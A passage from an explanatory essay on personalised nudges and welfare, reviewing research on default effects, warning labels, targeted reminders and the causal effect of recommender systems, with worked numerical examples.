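Sunstein answers that most nudges don't raise this difficulty. He distinguishes cases where people have clear preferences before the nudge, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where the nudge creates or changes their preferences.

Edna and the forgetful heart patient Luke have clear prior preferences, and Sugden agrees that the test works for them. He would call their preferences independent of context, since Luke, for example, would want his medicine however anyone asked him. Sunstein and Sugden still disagree about what to call such help. Sunstein says that satellite navigation is paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to be better than the driver at finding the way to the driver's own destination. Sugden replies that road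 atlases, car mechanics and gardeners would then be paternalistic too, and the word would lose any useful meaning.

One case of **weak self-control** is Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. His government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Ted cannot bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad. Sugden accepts that the test makes sense here too, but doubts that many people see themselves as Ted does. Somebody who eats cake against medical advice may give reasons for it, perhaps poor ones, rather than call it a mistake. She may say that she will change her diet when she is older, or that the experts keep changing their minds.

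Sunstein asked about 200 people online if they had any issue of self-control, "whether large or small". Seventy per cent said they did and 22 per cent said they did not. Sugden thinks the question is very easy to say yes to, since it covers every area of life. It also begins by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period, and gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, or almost 6 per cent over a year if nobody used the button twice. The share of people who want to be nudged probably lies between the survey's figure and the button's, because the survey counts anyone who admits to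 a slight weakness, while many people who would welcome a reminder would not lock themselves out.

Sunstein also cites surveys in several countries in which large majorities approved of nudges toward healthier living. Sugden accepts the finding but points out that people may approve because they think nudges are good for others, and put up with being nudged themselves as a minor inconvenience.

In the hardest cases, the nudge creates the preference. Mary, who liked whichever health plan her employer had chosen as the default, was one example. Another is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He follows his doctor's advice, whether the doctor recommends the operation and stresses what he could lose by refusing it, or advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein says that Thomas will be content either way, so, as with Mary, the test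 gives no basis for choosing between the two outcomes. Sunstein would instead investigate Thomas's welfare directly or look at what well-informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment is so secure. If Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a medical website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. His approval, like his choice, depended on how the doctor presented the options, so asking him afterwards gives another judgement that depends on context. Hypernudges make this problem worse because the company that arranges the options often also decides when and how to ask users whether they are satisfied.

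Investigating welfare directly requires some account of what welfare is. *Behavioral welfare economics* criticises all the usual accounts. It argues that those based on pleasure leave out other things people legitimately care about, those based on preferences give too little weight to biases, and lists of objective goods understate how much people differ. The last objection is awkward for anyone who wants to personalise nudges, because those differences are the reason to personalise them.

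### Choices that agree across settings

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without claiming to know anything about hidden preferences. They describe each decision as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as relevant to evaluating the options. Defaults and the order of a list are examples. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that the person would be willing to choose in that setting. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, when

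*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every relevant (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available.

An option *x* counts as better for a person than *y* only if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. By this rule, a worker who would join the pension whether or not enrollment is the default is better off in it. The rule does not rank joining and not joining for a worker who would accept either default.

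Bernheim and Rangel distinguish a feature of an option from an ancillary condition by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But the moment at which the individual decides has no fixed meaning once someone else is choosing for her, so they treat it as an ancillary condition.

The rule has two attractive properties. Its rankings never form a cycle, so a planner who makes one improvement after another cannot end up back at the start. It also never ranks an option that a person chose in a relevant setting below another she could have chosen there. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules with the second property, theirs ranks the most pairs of options.

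Bernheim and Rangel's rule often gives no answer where a choice architect most wants one. Suppose someone picks fruit when choosing a day ahead but cake when the moment comes. The earlier choice might be the better guide because temptation was absent, or the later one might be, because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that we cannot tell which from choices alone, and their rule leaves fruit and cake unranked.

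Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude settings that confuse or manipulate people, which would let their rule rank more options, but they want an explicit justification for each exclusion. Infante and colleagues reply that excluding choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired amounts to purifying the data. Unlike other forms of purification, however, Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not promise a complete ranking.

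### Learning from people who go against the default

To apply the rule, an analyst must know what the same person would choose in several settings, but an employer usually sees each worker in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much an analyst can learn by comparing groups of people across settings instead.

Suppose 80 per cent of workers enrol in a pension when enrolment is the default, and 50 per cent of a comparable group enrol when they have to sign up. If nobody would enrol only when they have to sign up, then 50 per cent would enrol in either case, 20 per cent would enrol in neither, and the other 30 per cent would follow the default.

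Goldin and Reck call the people who would choose the same way under both defaults consistent. Here they make up 70 per cent of the workforce. If *E*₀ is the enrolment rate when workers must sign up and *E*₁ is the rate under automatic enrolment, the share of consistent choosers who prefer to enrol is

*E*₀ / (*E*₀ + 1 − *E*₁) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) ≈ 71 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the groups are comparable, that no worker would reject the default whichever way it was set, that the default does not change what workers prefer, and that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. The last assumption fails for a worker who stays out under both defaults only because she gives too little weight to her old age. If some workers would reject either default, 71 per cent becomes the minimum share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment. But the conclusions about the whole workforce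 become much weaker, because the share who prefer enrolment could be as low as 30 per cent, even though at least half enrol under either default.

The calculation does not measure the preferences of the 30 per cent who follow the default. The share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment could therefore be anywhere from 50 per cent, if none of them prefers it, to 80 per cent, if all of them do. Applying the 71 per cent figure to this group assumes that a person's tendency to follow the default is unrelated to which option she prefers. On that assumption, about 21 of the 30 would prefer enrolment.

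Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases. Suppose that workers who want the pension would gain a lot from it, while those who would rather stay out would lose only a little if enrolled. Those who want it will take the trouble to sign up, but many of the others won't bother to opt out. The people who follow the default would then disproportionately be workers who slightly prefer to stay out of the plan.

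By this method, about 63 per cent of workers at the firm in Madrian and Shea's study of automatic enrolment were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice whatever the default. Of those, 78 per cent preferred to enrol. Estimates of the other workers' preferences depend on the assumptions used.

| Assumption about workers who follow the default | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of all workers who prefer enrolment |
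|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| Following the default is unrelated to preference | 78% | 78% |
| It is unrelated among workers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Workers follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The data are evidence against the assumption that how consistently people choose is unrelated to what they prefer. Groups with more consistent choosers also had a stronger preference for the pension. Workers who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those who earned under $20,000, allowing for age, race and sex.

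Among workers under 30 who earned less than $20,000, Goldin and Reck estimate that most preferred to stay out of the plan. Short-sightedness might explain this, but so might the rule that workers had to stay with their employer for two years to keep its contributions. The groups that most often stayed out were also the most likely to leave before then, so staying out may have been sensible for many of them. Heterogeneity is therefore a problem here too, because a default that suits about three-quarters of the workforce would steer a fairly predictable minority the wrong way.

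Experimenters can also learn something about the people who follow the default by making it easier for a random group to choose for themselves, without changing what they want. They might simplify the form or give people more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. At first, 40 per cent agree when they have to opt in and 65 per cent when they have to opt out. So 75 per cent make the same choice under either default, and 53 per cent of those prefer to share their data. When choosing becomes easier, the two figures are 45 and 50 per cent, and 95 per cent choose consistently. Of the additional 20 per cent who now choose consistently, a quarter prefer to share (5 points out of 20), so the original 53 per cent would have been a poor estimate for them.

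Software companies could run such tests easily, since they can change a form for a random group of users overnight. But the tests would only show what proportion of the group prefers to share its data, such as a quarter, and a personalised system would need to know which users those are.

### When the evidence is clicks

Users tend to open the posts at the top of a feed, much as workers tend to stay in a default pension plan. Someone who scrolls past three posts to open the fourth resembles a worker who opts out. A company could randomize the order to see which posts people open regardless of position.

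But shuffling removes only the effect of position. Goldin and Reck warn that if a bias pushes people the same way in every arrangement, their consistent choices will reflect that bias. Someone who can't resist gossip will open it whether it appears at the top of the feed or the bottom, so her clicks will show a consistent preference for gossip even if she regrets reading it.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this problem in their 2022 paper *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, giving each user two sets of preferences. The deliberate set reflects the value of the content compared with other uses of her time. The impulsive set responds to whatever is tempting now, and while it is active she keeps going even if her deliberate preferences favour stopping. The platform sees only how much she consumes, so even a platform that wants to benefit its users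 can harm them if it treats longer use as a sign of greater benefit.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that, by her deliberate preferences, a user gets 1 unit of value from each of the first ten posts in a visit and none from the rest, and that each post takes time worth half a unit. She would like to stop after ten, with a net benefit of 5. But after the tenth post and each later one, she has a probability *p* of viewing another on impulse, so she views *p*/(1 − *p*) extra posts on average.

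| Feed | Average posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ten worthwhile posts, *p* = 0.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Ten worthwhile posts, *p* = 0.9 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Ten worthwhile posts, *p* = 0.95 | 29 | −4.5 |
| Twenty worthwhile posts, *p* = 0.5 | 21 | 9.5 |

Making the feed more tempting and making it more worthwhile both increase use. The second and fourth feeds would produce similar counts of posts viewed, but the user gets almost nothing from one and a good deal from the other. With the third feed, she would be better off never opening the app. In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, a user who foresees this may stay away, so a platform can eventually lose users by making its content harder to put down.

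One remedy is to ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ranking by engagement on Twitter. The researchers asked participants about posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for them and about a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Participants did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. When the researchers ranked posts by what participants said they wanted, the selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to the other side, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers.

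This study reordered posts that people had already rated, so nobody used the new feed over time. In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues randomly assigned 6,488 participants to receive recommendations based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

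The two-preference model would lead us to expect this trade of some clicks for more satisfaction, but the trade does not establish that the stated preferences are the true ones. Saying in a survey that one would like more foreign news takes little effort, and the same person may reasonably not want to read it when tired in the evening. If we counted both clicks and survey answers as choices, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank two posts only where clicks and survey answers agreed, so it would leave the foreign news and the gossip unranked.

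## Whom personalised nudges help: evidence from experiments

Even if we knew what a person preferred, we would still have to find out whether a nudge moves them toward it. Most experiments on nudges report only an average effect, which, as in the pension example, doesn't show whether the people who changed their behaviour had anything to gain from it.

### Average success and individual harm

Thunström, Gilbert and Ritten (2018) tested a reminder intended to curb spending in *Nudges that hurt those already hurting*. They grouped people by how much spending money pains them. Spendthrifts feel too little of this pain and spend more than they would like, tightwads feel too much and spend less than they would like, and a third group is content with what it spends. According to a University of Wyoming press release, *Research suggests budget reminders cause unexpected consumer behavior* (2017),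 the work grew out of a study of what people would pay for local honey. The reminder told participants that the less they spent in the study, the more money they would have for other things.

Only the tightwads cut their spending. The spendthrifts, whom the researchers had expected to cut back, spent as much as before. (Behavioral Scientist mistakenly reports that the spendthrifts cut back too.) Any fall in average spending therefore came entirely from people who already spent too little. Thunström and colleagues then tried a message meant to encourage spending. Participants took it as another reminder about money, and again only the tightwads spent less.

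*Welfare effects of nudges* (Thunström, 2019) describes an experiment with 417 Americans in which calorie labels produced a similar pattern. Participants imagined eating out and picked their favourite of two pasta dishes. Some of them then learned that the favourite had 1,000 calories and the other dish 500. People with little self-control over food, whom the label was supposed to help most, tended to feel bad about receiving this information, and it reduced what they would pay for the higher-calorie dish by less than it did for other people. The average participant valued the information at 39 cents, but about 45 per cent would rather have paid than see it. Nobody bought or ate anything, so the dollar amounts are rough.

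Home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save, are a larger and more realistic case. They count as personalised nudges because each comparison uses the 100 nearest homes of similar size and the tips depend on the household's own past use. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2016) studied a programme in New York State that randomly assigned about 20,000 gas customers either to receive the letters or not. After one winter, they asked recipients to choose between a second year of letters and various sums of money. For example, someone who preferred four more letters and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque alone valued the letters at a dollar or more. Some of the choices also let people give up money to stop the letters. The utility then sent households the letters or cheques they had picked, so the choices had real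 consequences.

*The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, from the research network J-PAL, gives the final results. On average, households would pay about $2.80 for the second year of letters. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 per cent would not have wanted the letters even for free, and some of that group would have paid to avoid them. Reminding people that the letters compared them with their neighbours lowered the average value by 69 cents. Heavy users were more likely than others to say that the letters made them feel pressured or guilty.

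Saving energy also cost households about $2.10 each in money, time, discomfort and bad feeling. With those costs included, the second year of letters increased welfare by only 77 cents per household. Leaving them out would have overstated the gain almost fourfold. The programme was still worth running, but a large minority of recipients would have been happier without it.

### Why the spread of errors matters

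A nudge can reduce people's average error and still make them worse off. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, explain this with a warning label on sugary drinks. Some buyers pay too little attention to their health and drink too much. Others, whom they call health nuts, already think about their health and drink the right amount. If the inattentive buyers ignore the label and the health nuts overreact to it, average consumption falls as intended, but only because the health nuts now drink less than is best for them.

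To measure the damage, let γ be a buyer's error, meaning the number of dollars by which she overvalues the drink when she decides whether to buy it. The nudge changes her valuation by τ, so her error becomes γ + τ. Doubling the error roughly doubles the range of cases in which she makes the wrong choice, and it also doubles the average cost of a wrong choice. Her expected loss therefore grows with the square of the error, and for the whole population it depends on

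E[(γ + τ)²] = (E[γ] + E[τ])² + Var(γ) + 2Cov(γ, τ) + Var(τ).

An ordinary trial estimates only E[τ], the average effect. The covariance is negative, which reduces the loss, when the nudge lowers valuations most among the people who overvalue the drink most. The variance of τ measures how much the nudge's effect differs between people, and it adds to the loss unless those differences match the errors.

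Suppose half the buyers overvalue a drink by $2 and the other half value it correctly. Each of the three labels below lowers the average valuation by $1.

| Label | Error of inattentive buyers | Error of health nuts | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | $2 | $0 | $1 | 2 |
| Moves everybody by $1 | $1 | −$1 | $0 | 1 |
| Moves only the inattentive, by $2 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
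| Moves only the health nuts, by $2 | $2 | −$2 | $0 | 4 |

Measuring average valuations in a trial could not distinguish these labels, even though one removes every error and another makes the loss twice as large as it would be with no label.

A tax raises the price for everybody, so a well-chosen tax already offsets the average error. The result therefore implies that, once such a tax is in place, a label can improve choices only by making people's errors more alike. If everyone was making the same error to begin with, a label that corrects only half the buyers can do harm.

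Allcott and colleagues estimated these quantities in two online experiments. In the first, 1,267 car owners said what they would pay for each of two cars if fuel were free, then made hypothetical choices between leasing them. One car does 23 miles to the gallon and the other does 30. The researchers subtracted the fuel costs implied by each person's mileage and local fuel prices to work out what each car was worth to that person, and compared this with what the person then offered to pay.

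In the drinks experiment, 2,619 people chose between sugary drinks and sugar-free substitutes, and about a fifth of them received drinks they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's error from a nutrition quiz and a question about whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. In both experiments, participants made one set of choices without labels and then a second set in which randomly chosen groups saw different labels and a control group saw none.

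| | Cars (per year) | Drinks (per 12-pack) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in favour of the thirstier car or sugary drink | $135 | $2.56 |
| Cost to other people | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average fall in valuation caused by labels | $59 | $0.43 |
| Standard deviation of the labels' effect | $174 | $0.86 |
| Effect on people with larger errors | no detectable difference | smaller |

All the labels moved people in the intended direction on average, but their effects varied widely and were not concentrated among the people who needed them. If the car labels had affected everyone equally, the gain would have been $4.36 per car per year, including the benefit to the climate. The variation in their effects cost $4.43, leaving a loss of 7 cents. The drink labels slightly increased welfare where there was no tax on sugary drinks, but reduced it where the tax was already at its best level.

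The graphic warning had the largest average effect of the three drink labels, but it was also the worst targeted. Its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much was only about a third of its effect on everyone else. People would also pay about $1 per 12-pack to avoid the graphic warning, but about $2 to have a plain nutrition label. The label with the largest average effect would therefore probably have been the wrong choice for a health department.

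Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to hold outside the experiments. The estimates for drinks also depend on strong assumptions about what a quiz and a question about self-control reveal. A person who drinks more than she thinks she should may still be drinking what she wants. The general point about averages doesn't depend on those estimates, and it is the best argument for personalised nudges, which could in principle correct each person's error exactly.

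### Does fitting the nudge to the person work?

Plenty of evidence shows that nudges in general change behaviour. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes in five markets. The average nudge reduced household electricity use by 4.75 per cent, about as much as an 11 per cent tax would. Nudges toward flu vaccination raised the chance of vaccination by about 35 per cent of its original level, although the median study found only 18 per cent. To estimate welfare, List and colleagues mainly assume that nudges reduce people's mistakes, an assumption that the label experiments call into question. They report that their ranking of nudges against taxes and subsidies holds under other assumptions.

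Those averages don't show whether a nudge fitted to the individual works better than one that is the same for everybody. Mills (2020), in *A Theory of Personalised Nudging*, compared the two in a randomised experiment with 962 participants, who saw made-up political advertisements containing nudges. He found only limited evidence that impersonal nudges influenced people's decisions. He personalised the method of nudging, the outcome the advertisement nudged people toward, or both. All three kinds of personalisation influenced decisions significantly more than impersonal nudges did, and more than no nudge.

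In an earlier experiment on passwords, Eyal Pe'er and colleagues also found that personalisation helped. According to Behavioral Scientist, they asked people how they make decisions, for instance whether they rely on intuition, and matched each person to the nudge most likely to work on people who decide that way. Those who received a matched nudge chose stronger passwords than those who received an unmatched one.

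Personalisation made no detectable difference in the car experiment. One of the four labels calculated fuel costs from the participant's own mileage and fuel price, while another used official figures that assumed 15,000 miles a year. The average participant drove about 10,800 miles, so the official label exaggerated the savings for many people. It put the savings from the more efficient car at $400 a year, when the average was about $304. On average, the personal label still had about the same effect as the others. The estimates suggested that it influenced heavy drivers more and light drivers less, as we might expect, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

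These results are compatible because the experiments personalised different things. Mills and Pe'er matched the nudge to how people make decisions or what they prefer. The car label only made the fuel-cost information more accurate, which may not influence drivers who ignore fuel costs.

The experiments also measure different kinds of success. Most people presumably want a strong password, so a nudge that leads more of them to create one probably helps them, but a political advertisement can change more votes without serving the voters. The statistically significant difference in Mills's experiment is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but choices about invented advertisements may be easier to change than real votes. The public seems to distinguish between uses of personalisation. Behavioral Scientist cites work by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues, who found that people generally approve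 of personalised product recommendations but are less favourable to personalised political advertising.

### Whom to remind

Personalising can also mean deciding whom to nudge at all. A university that wants to remind students about financial aid may not want to send ten messages to everyone, including those who will ignore them. It could choose recipients by *predicted behaviour*, meaning how likely each student is to apply without a reminder, or by *nudge effect*, meaning how much the reminder changes that likelihood. For students with characteristics *x*, such as age, grades and credits earned, these are

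*f*(*x*) = P(Y(0) = 1 | *x*) and *τ*(*x*) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | *x*].

The university can estimate *f* from past records, but it has to run an experiment to estimate *τ*. Many organisations therefore use *f* and focus on the people at greatest risk of a bad outcome.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested this practice with data on over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The students already received federal aid but had to renew their application, the FAFSA, every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural design group ideas42 randomly assigned some of them to receive extra emails and texts in the months before a priority deadline at the end of June. One text said that many people renew in half an hour or less, another listed when students could get help in person, and a third told students that their status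 was "NOT RENEWED". The rest got only the college's usual emails.

On average, the reminders raised the share of students who filed by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37 to 43 per cent, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38 to 50 per cent. Athey and colleagues then asked how much of the 2017 gain the university could have kept if it had reminded only half the students. They could answer this without another trial because the original assignment was random. In any group selected by a rule for choosing whom to remind, about half the students had received the reminders and half had not. The difference in filing rates between the two halves shows the effect of reminding that group. To avoid overstating the rules' benefits, the researchers always tested each rule on students whose data had not been used to build it.

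| How the university picks half the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without a reminder | under a third |
| At random | half |
| Largest nudge effect, estimated by a causal forest | about 68% |
| Largest nudge effect, estimated from the chance of filing | about 75% |

Targeting the students who seemed to need help most did considerably worse than choosing students at random. The causal forest in the third row did clearly better than random choice. This method repeatedly divides students into groups so that the estimated effect of the reminder differs as much as possible between them, then combines the results of thousands of such divisions. The rule in the last row is much simpler and did better still, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 67 to 84 per cent.

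The simpler rule assumes that a reminder changes every student's log-odds of filing by the same amount. If *p* is the probability that a student files, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Let *β* be the change that the reminder makes. Then

log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] = log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *β*,

where *p*₀ is the probability without the reminder and *p*₁ the probability with it. Take *β* = 0.5, which is roughly the change that took the whole group from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

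| Chance of filing without the reminder | Chance with the reminder | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The reminder gives all three students the same push, perhaps by making the form seem slightly less trouble. A student who has dropped out and doesn't plan to return needs a much bigger push, and a student who always files early doesn't need one. The push makes the most difference to students who are about as likely to file as not. For small values of *β*, the gain is approximately *β* *p*₀(1 − *p*₀), which is largest when *p*₀ is one half.

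The data fit this account. Students who had left college by the time the reminders went out did respond, but less than those still enrolled. The best results came from reminding students with intermediate chances first and those with the lowest chances last. Picking the students most likely to file also did fairly well, despite the small gain the table shows at 95 per cent. Only 37 per cent of the control group filed on time, so the more promising half of the students must have included many whose chances were near the middle.

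The simple rule beat the causal forest because reminders have modest effects that are hard to distinguish from noise, even with 25,000 students in the 2017 trial. The forest can in principle detect any pattern in the effects, but it has to estimate a separate effect for each kind of student. The simple rule predicts each student's chance of filing, which is much easier, and then estimates only one more number, *β*, from all the students. When Athey and colleagues simulated reminders whose effects varied much more between students, the forest did best.

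Constant log-odds is therefore a convenient assumption that happened to suit these reminders. It would have misled the North American bank that mailed its likeliest buyers and got no extra sales. Because purchases there were so rare, the formula implies that a mailing should do most for the likeliest buyers. But those buyers would mostly have bought anyway, whereas many of the colleges' likeliest filers were undecided. Nobody could have known this without an experiment. Athey and colleagues cite a similar finding by Eva Ascarza on customer retention: targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those whom the offer would persuade to stay.

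Targeting had little practical value for the students, as Athey and colleagues accept. Texts cost very little, and the researchers found no sign that the reminders put anyone off filing. Reminding everybody would achieve the whole gain, while the best targeting rule would lose a quarter of it to spare half the students some messages. Targeting matters more when each nudge is expensive, when it annoys people, or when different people need different nudges.

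It also raises a question of fairness. The students least likely to file may be those who would suffer most from losing financial aid, and a university could reasonably give their applications more weight. Athey and colleagues suggest also using the estimates to find the people a nudge fails to reach and design something better for them. A student who won't open a text about the form might fill it in if an adviser sat with her.

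### The largest effect and the largest benefit

The financial-aid experiment is a favourable case for targeting by nudge effect because filing on time is good for nearly every student who plans to stay in college. Where the target suits some people and harms others, the person whom a nudge moves most may be the person it harms most. The benefit of nudging person *i* is roughly

*τ*ᵢ*b*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ,

where *τ*ᵢ is the change in the probability that she picks the option, *b*ᵢ is how much better off the option makes her, and *c*ᵢ is the cost to her of being nudged. Suppose a nudge raises the chance of buying some financial product by 12 percentage points in a group that loses $50 from each purchase, and by 3 points in a group that gains $200. Ignoring *c*, nudging someone in the responsive group does $6 of harm on average, while nudging someone in the other group does $6 of good. Software that ranked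 people by *τ* alone would start with the responsive group.

Something similar seems to have happened with pensions. Thunström describes research by Anders Anderson and David Robinson on a nudge that encouraged people to take charge of their retirement savings. The nudge had the most effect on people who wrongly believed they understood finance, and they ended up with less than if they had stayed in the default plan. A system trained to find the most responsive savers would have targeted these people.

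*Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) used field data and several experiments to show that a wide variety of nudges had more effect on people with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and weaker numerical skills. Nudges toward better options therefore narrowed the gap between these people and everyone else. But people who are easier to nudge toward a good pension are probably also easier to nudge toward an expensive loan, and a lender's software could learn to find them without any record of their income or education.

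Experiments on energy use show that the goals of the nudger and the nudged can differ even when the cause is good. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) used causal forests to predict which households respond most to repeated letters nudging them to save electricity. The average saving was 9 kilowatt-hours a month, but the predictions ranged from about 1 to 33. A utility could save more energy per letter by writing first to the households at the top of that range. But it could not tell from these predictions which of those households were among the third that would rather not get the letters.

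Allcott and Kessler show that nudges can be targeted by benefit. They had asked recipients what the letters were worth to them, so they could train an algorithm to predict which households' letters would produce the largest welfare gains, counting the household's own valuation, the cost of the letters and the reduction in pollution. Sending letters to those households would roughly double the programme's welfare gains. Inviting people to sign up would not achieve this, because inertia would keep out many who would value the letters.

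The method depends on information that behaviour alone doesn't supply. The households had received the letters for a year before they made choices with real money about whether to continue. But people can make the same errors in deciding what they would pay as in any other choice. The diners with little self-control who put a negative value on calorie counts may have been right that the information would only spoil their meal, or they may have been avoiding information that would eventually have helped them. An algorithm that relied on their valuations would stop showing them the labels. One designed to change their diet would keep trying labels and warnings until something worked, and its designers would need some other evidence that the diners wanted to change.

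## How much of what recommenders deliver people would have found anyway

Many everyday nudges come from recommender systems, software that uses records of past behaviour to pick and rank items for each user. Analysts have often measured these systems by counting clicks, and before 2015 they used this method to attribute roughly 10 to 30 per cent of activity and revenue on shopping sites to recommendations. But these counts include the sure things, users who would have reached the same item without the recommendation.

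### A natural experiment on Amazon

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. She is probably interested in winter clothing generally and might have searched for a hat anyway. The paper calls this a convenience click, because the recommendation only saved her effort. A click is causal if the user would not otherwise have viewed the product.

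Switching off recommendations for a random group of users would show how many products people would have found anyway, but only Amazon could do that. Sharma and colleagues instead used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a toolbar in Internet Explorer. Over nine months from September 2013, these people made about 23 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. The researchers could tell from each page's web address whether the visitor had arrived through a search, a recommendation or some other route.

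Sharma and colleagues found about 4,300 surges in which daily visits to one product suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. They required steady direct visits because whatever causes a surge can also create interest in related products. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television in 2013, for example, some viewers may have become curious about his older books too, and would have looked for them without Amazon's help. If direct visits to the recommended products don't rise, such a general increase in interest is unlikely.

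Suppose, for example, that a product normally has 100 visitors a day, who click on its recommendations 12 times. On the day of a surge, it has 1,100 visitors and 42 clicks. Interest in the recommended products hasn't changed, so there should be no more convenience clicks than usual. The 30 extra clicks must therefore be causal, a rate of 3 per cent for the 1,000 extra visitors. At that rate, the usual 100 visitors make 3 causal clicks a day, a quarter of their 12.

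The actual estimates were also about 3 per cent and a quarter. Clicks on recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30 per cent of visits to product pages. If recommendations caused a quarter of these visits too, they caused roughly 8 per cent of all visits to product pages. That fits a randomised trial of 600,000 users on a Latin American shopping site, which Sharma and colleagues cite. Users who saw recommendations viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages than those who did not.

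Sharma and colleagues regard their estimate of a quarter as an upper limit. Their calculation assumes that any visitor on a normal day might click only because of the recommendation, although some would have found the product anyway. People would probably also search more if the site stopped recommending products altogether. But the requirement for steady demand favoured products whose recommendations attracted little interest, which lowers the estimate. The products with surges were also more popular than most, and ebooks were over-represented among them.

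The links in the study, headed "Customers who bought this also bought", depended on the product and not on who was looking at it, so the result may not apply to a homepage personalized for each user.

### Why prediction favours sure things

Personalisation could make the proportion of sure things larger or smaller, depending on what the software tries to predict. In the notation used earlier, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) record whether a user picks an item with and without the recommendation. A system trained to predict consumption estimates

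P(*Y*(1) = 1) = P(sure thing) + P(persuadable),

and gives the two kinds of user equal credit. Suppose it can recommend one of two albums to a listener.

| Album | Chance she plays it without the recommendation | Chance with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release by her favourite artist | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Album by an artist she has never heard of | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

When the system recommends a listener's favourite artist, she plays the album nine times out of ten. The system records this as a great success, although the other recommendation would have made more than three times as much difference.

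Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020) point out in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* that most recommenders rest on an assumption that need not be true, namely that a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase in proportion to what that chance would have been without it. If it were true, the most likely purchases would also be the ones whose chances recommendations raised most, which is not the case for the two albums.

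A company can't tell from its ordinary logs how much of what it recommends people would have found anyway. Each user either saw a recommendation or didn't, and comparing the two groups is misleading because the system selected who saw it. Suppose it recommends a horror film to 1,000 horror fans, of whom 300 watch it, and not to 1,000 other people, of whom 20 watch it. The viewing rates differ by 28 percentage points, but the same log is consistent with very different effects. If 250 of the fans would have watched the film anyway, the recommendation raised their viewing rate by only 5 points. If only 50 would have, it raised the rate by 25 points.

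Some randomness in the recommendations solves the problem, provided the company records the probabilities. Let *P* be the probability that the system recommends an item to a user, *Z* be 1 if it does so and 0 if not, and *Y* be 1 if the user then picks the item. Sato and colleagues estimate the effect as

*ZY*/*P* − (1 − *Z*)*Y*/(1 − *P*).

For any one user this is a very poor estimate, but over many random recommendations it averages out to *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Dividing by the probabilities gives extra weight to rare cases. If the system recommends the film to horror fans 80 per cent of the time, each fan who doesn't get the recommendation counts five times, because she also represents four similar fans who did. As *P* approaches 1, a few people represent everyone else and the estimate becomes very noisy. If the system always recommends the film to horror fans, there are no data on what they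 would have done without the recommendation.

### Selection, exposure and targeting at Netflix

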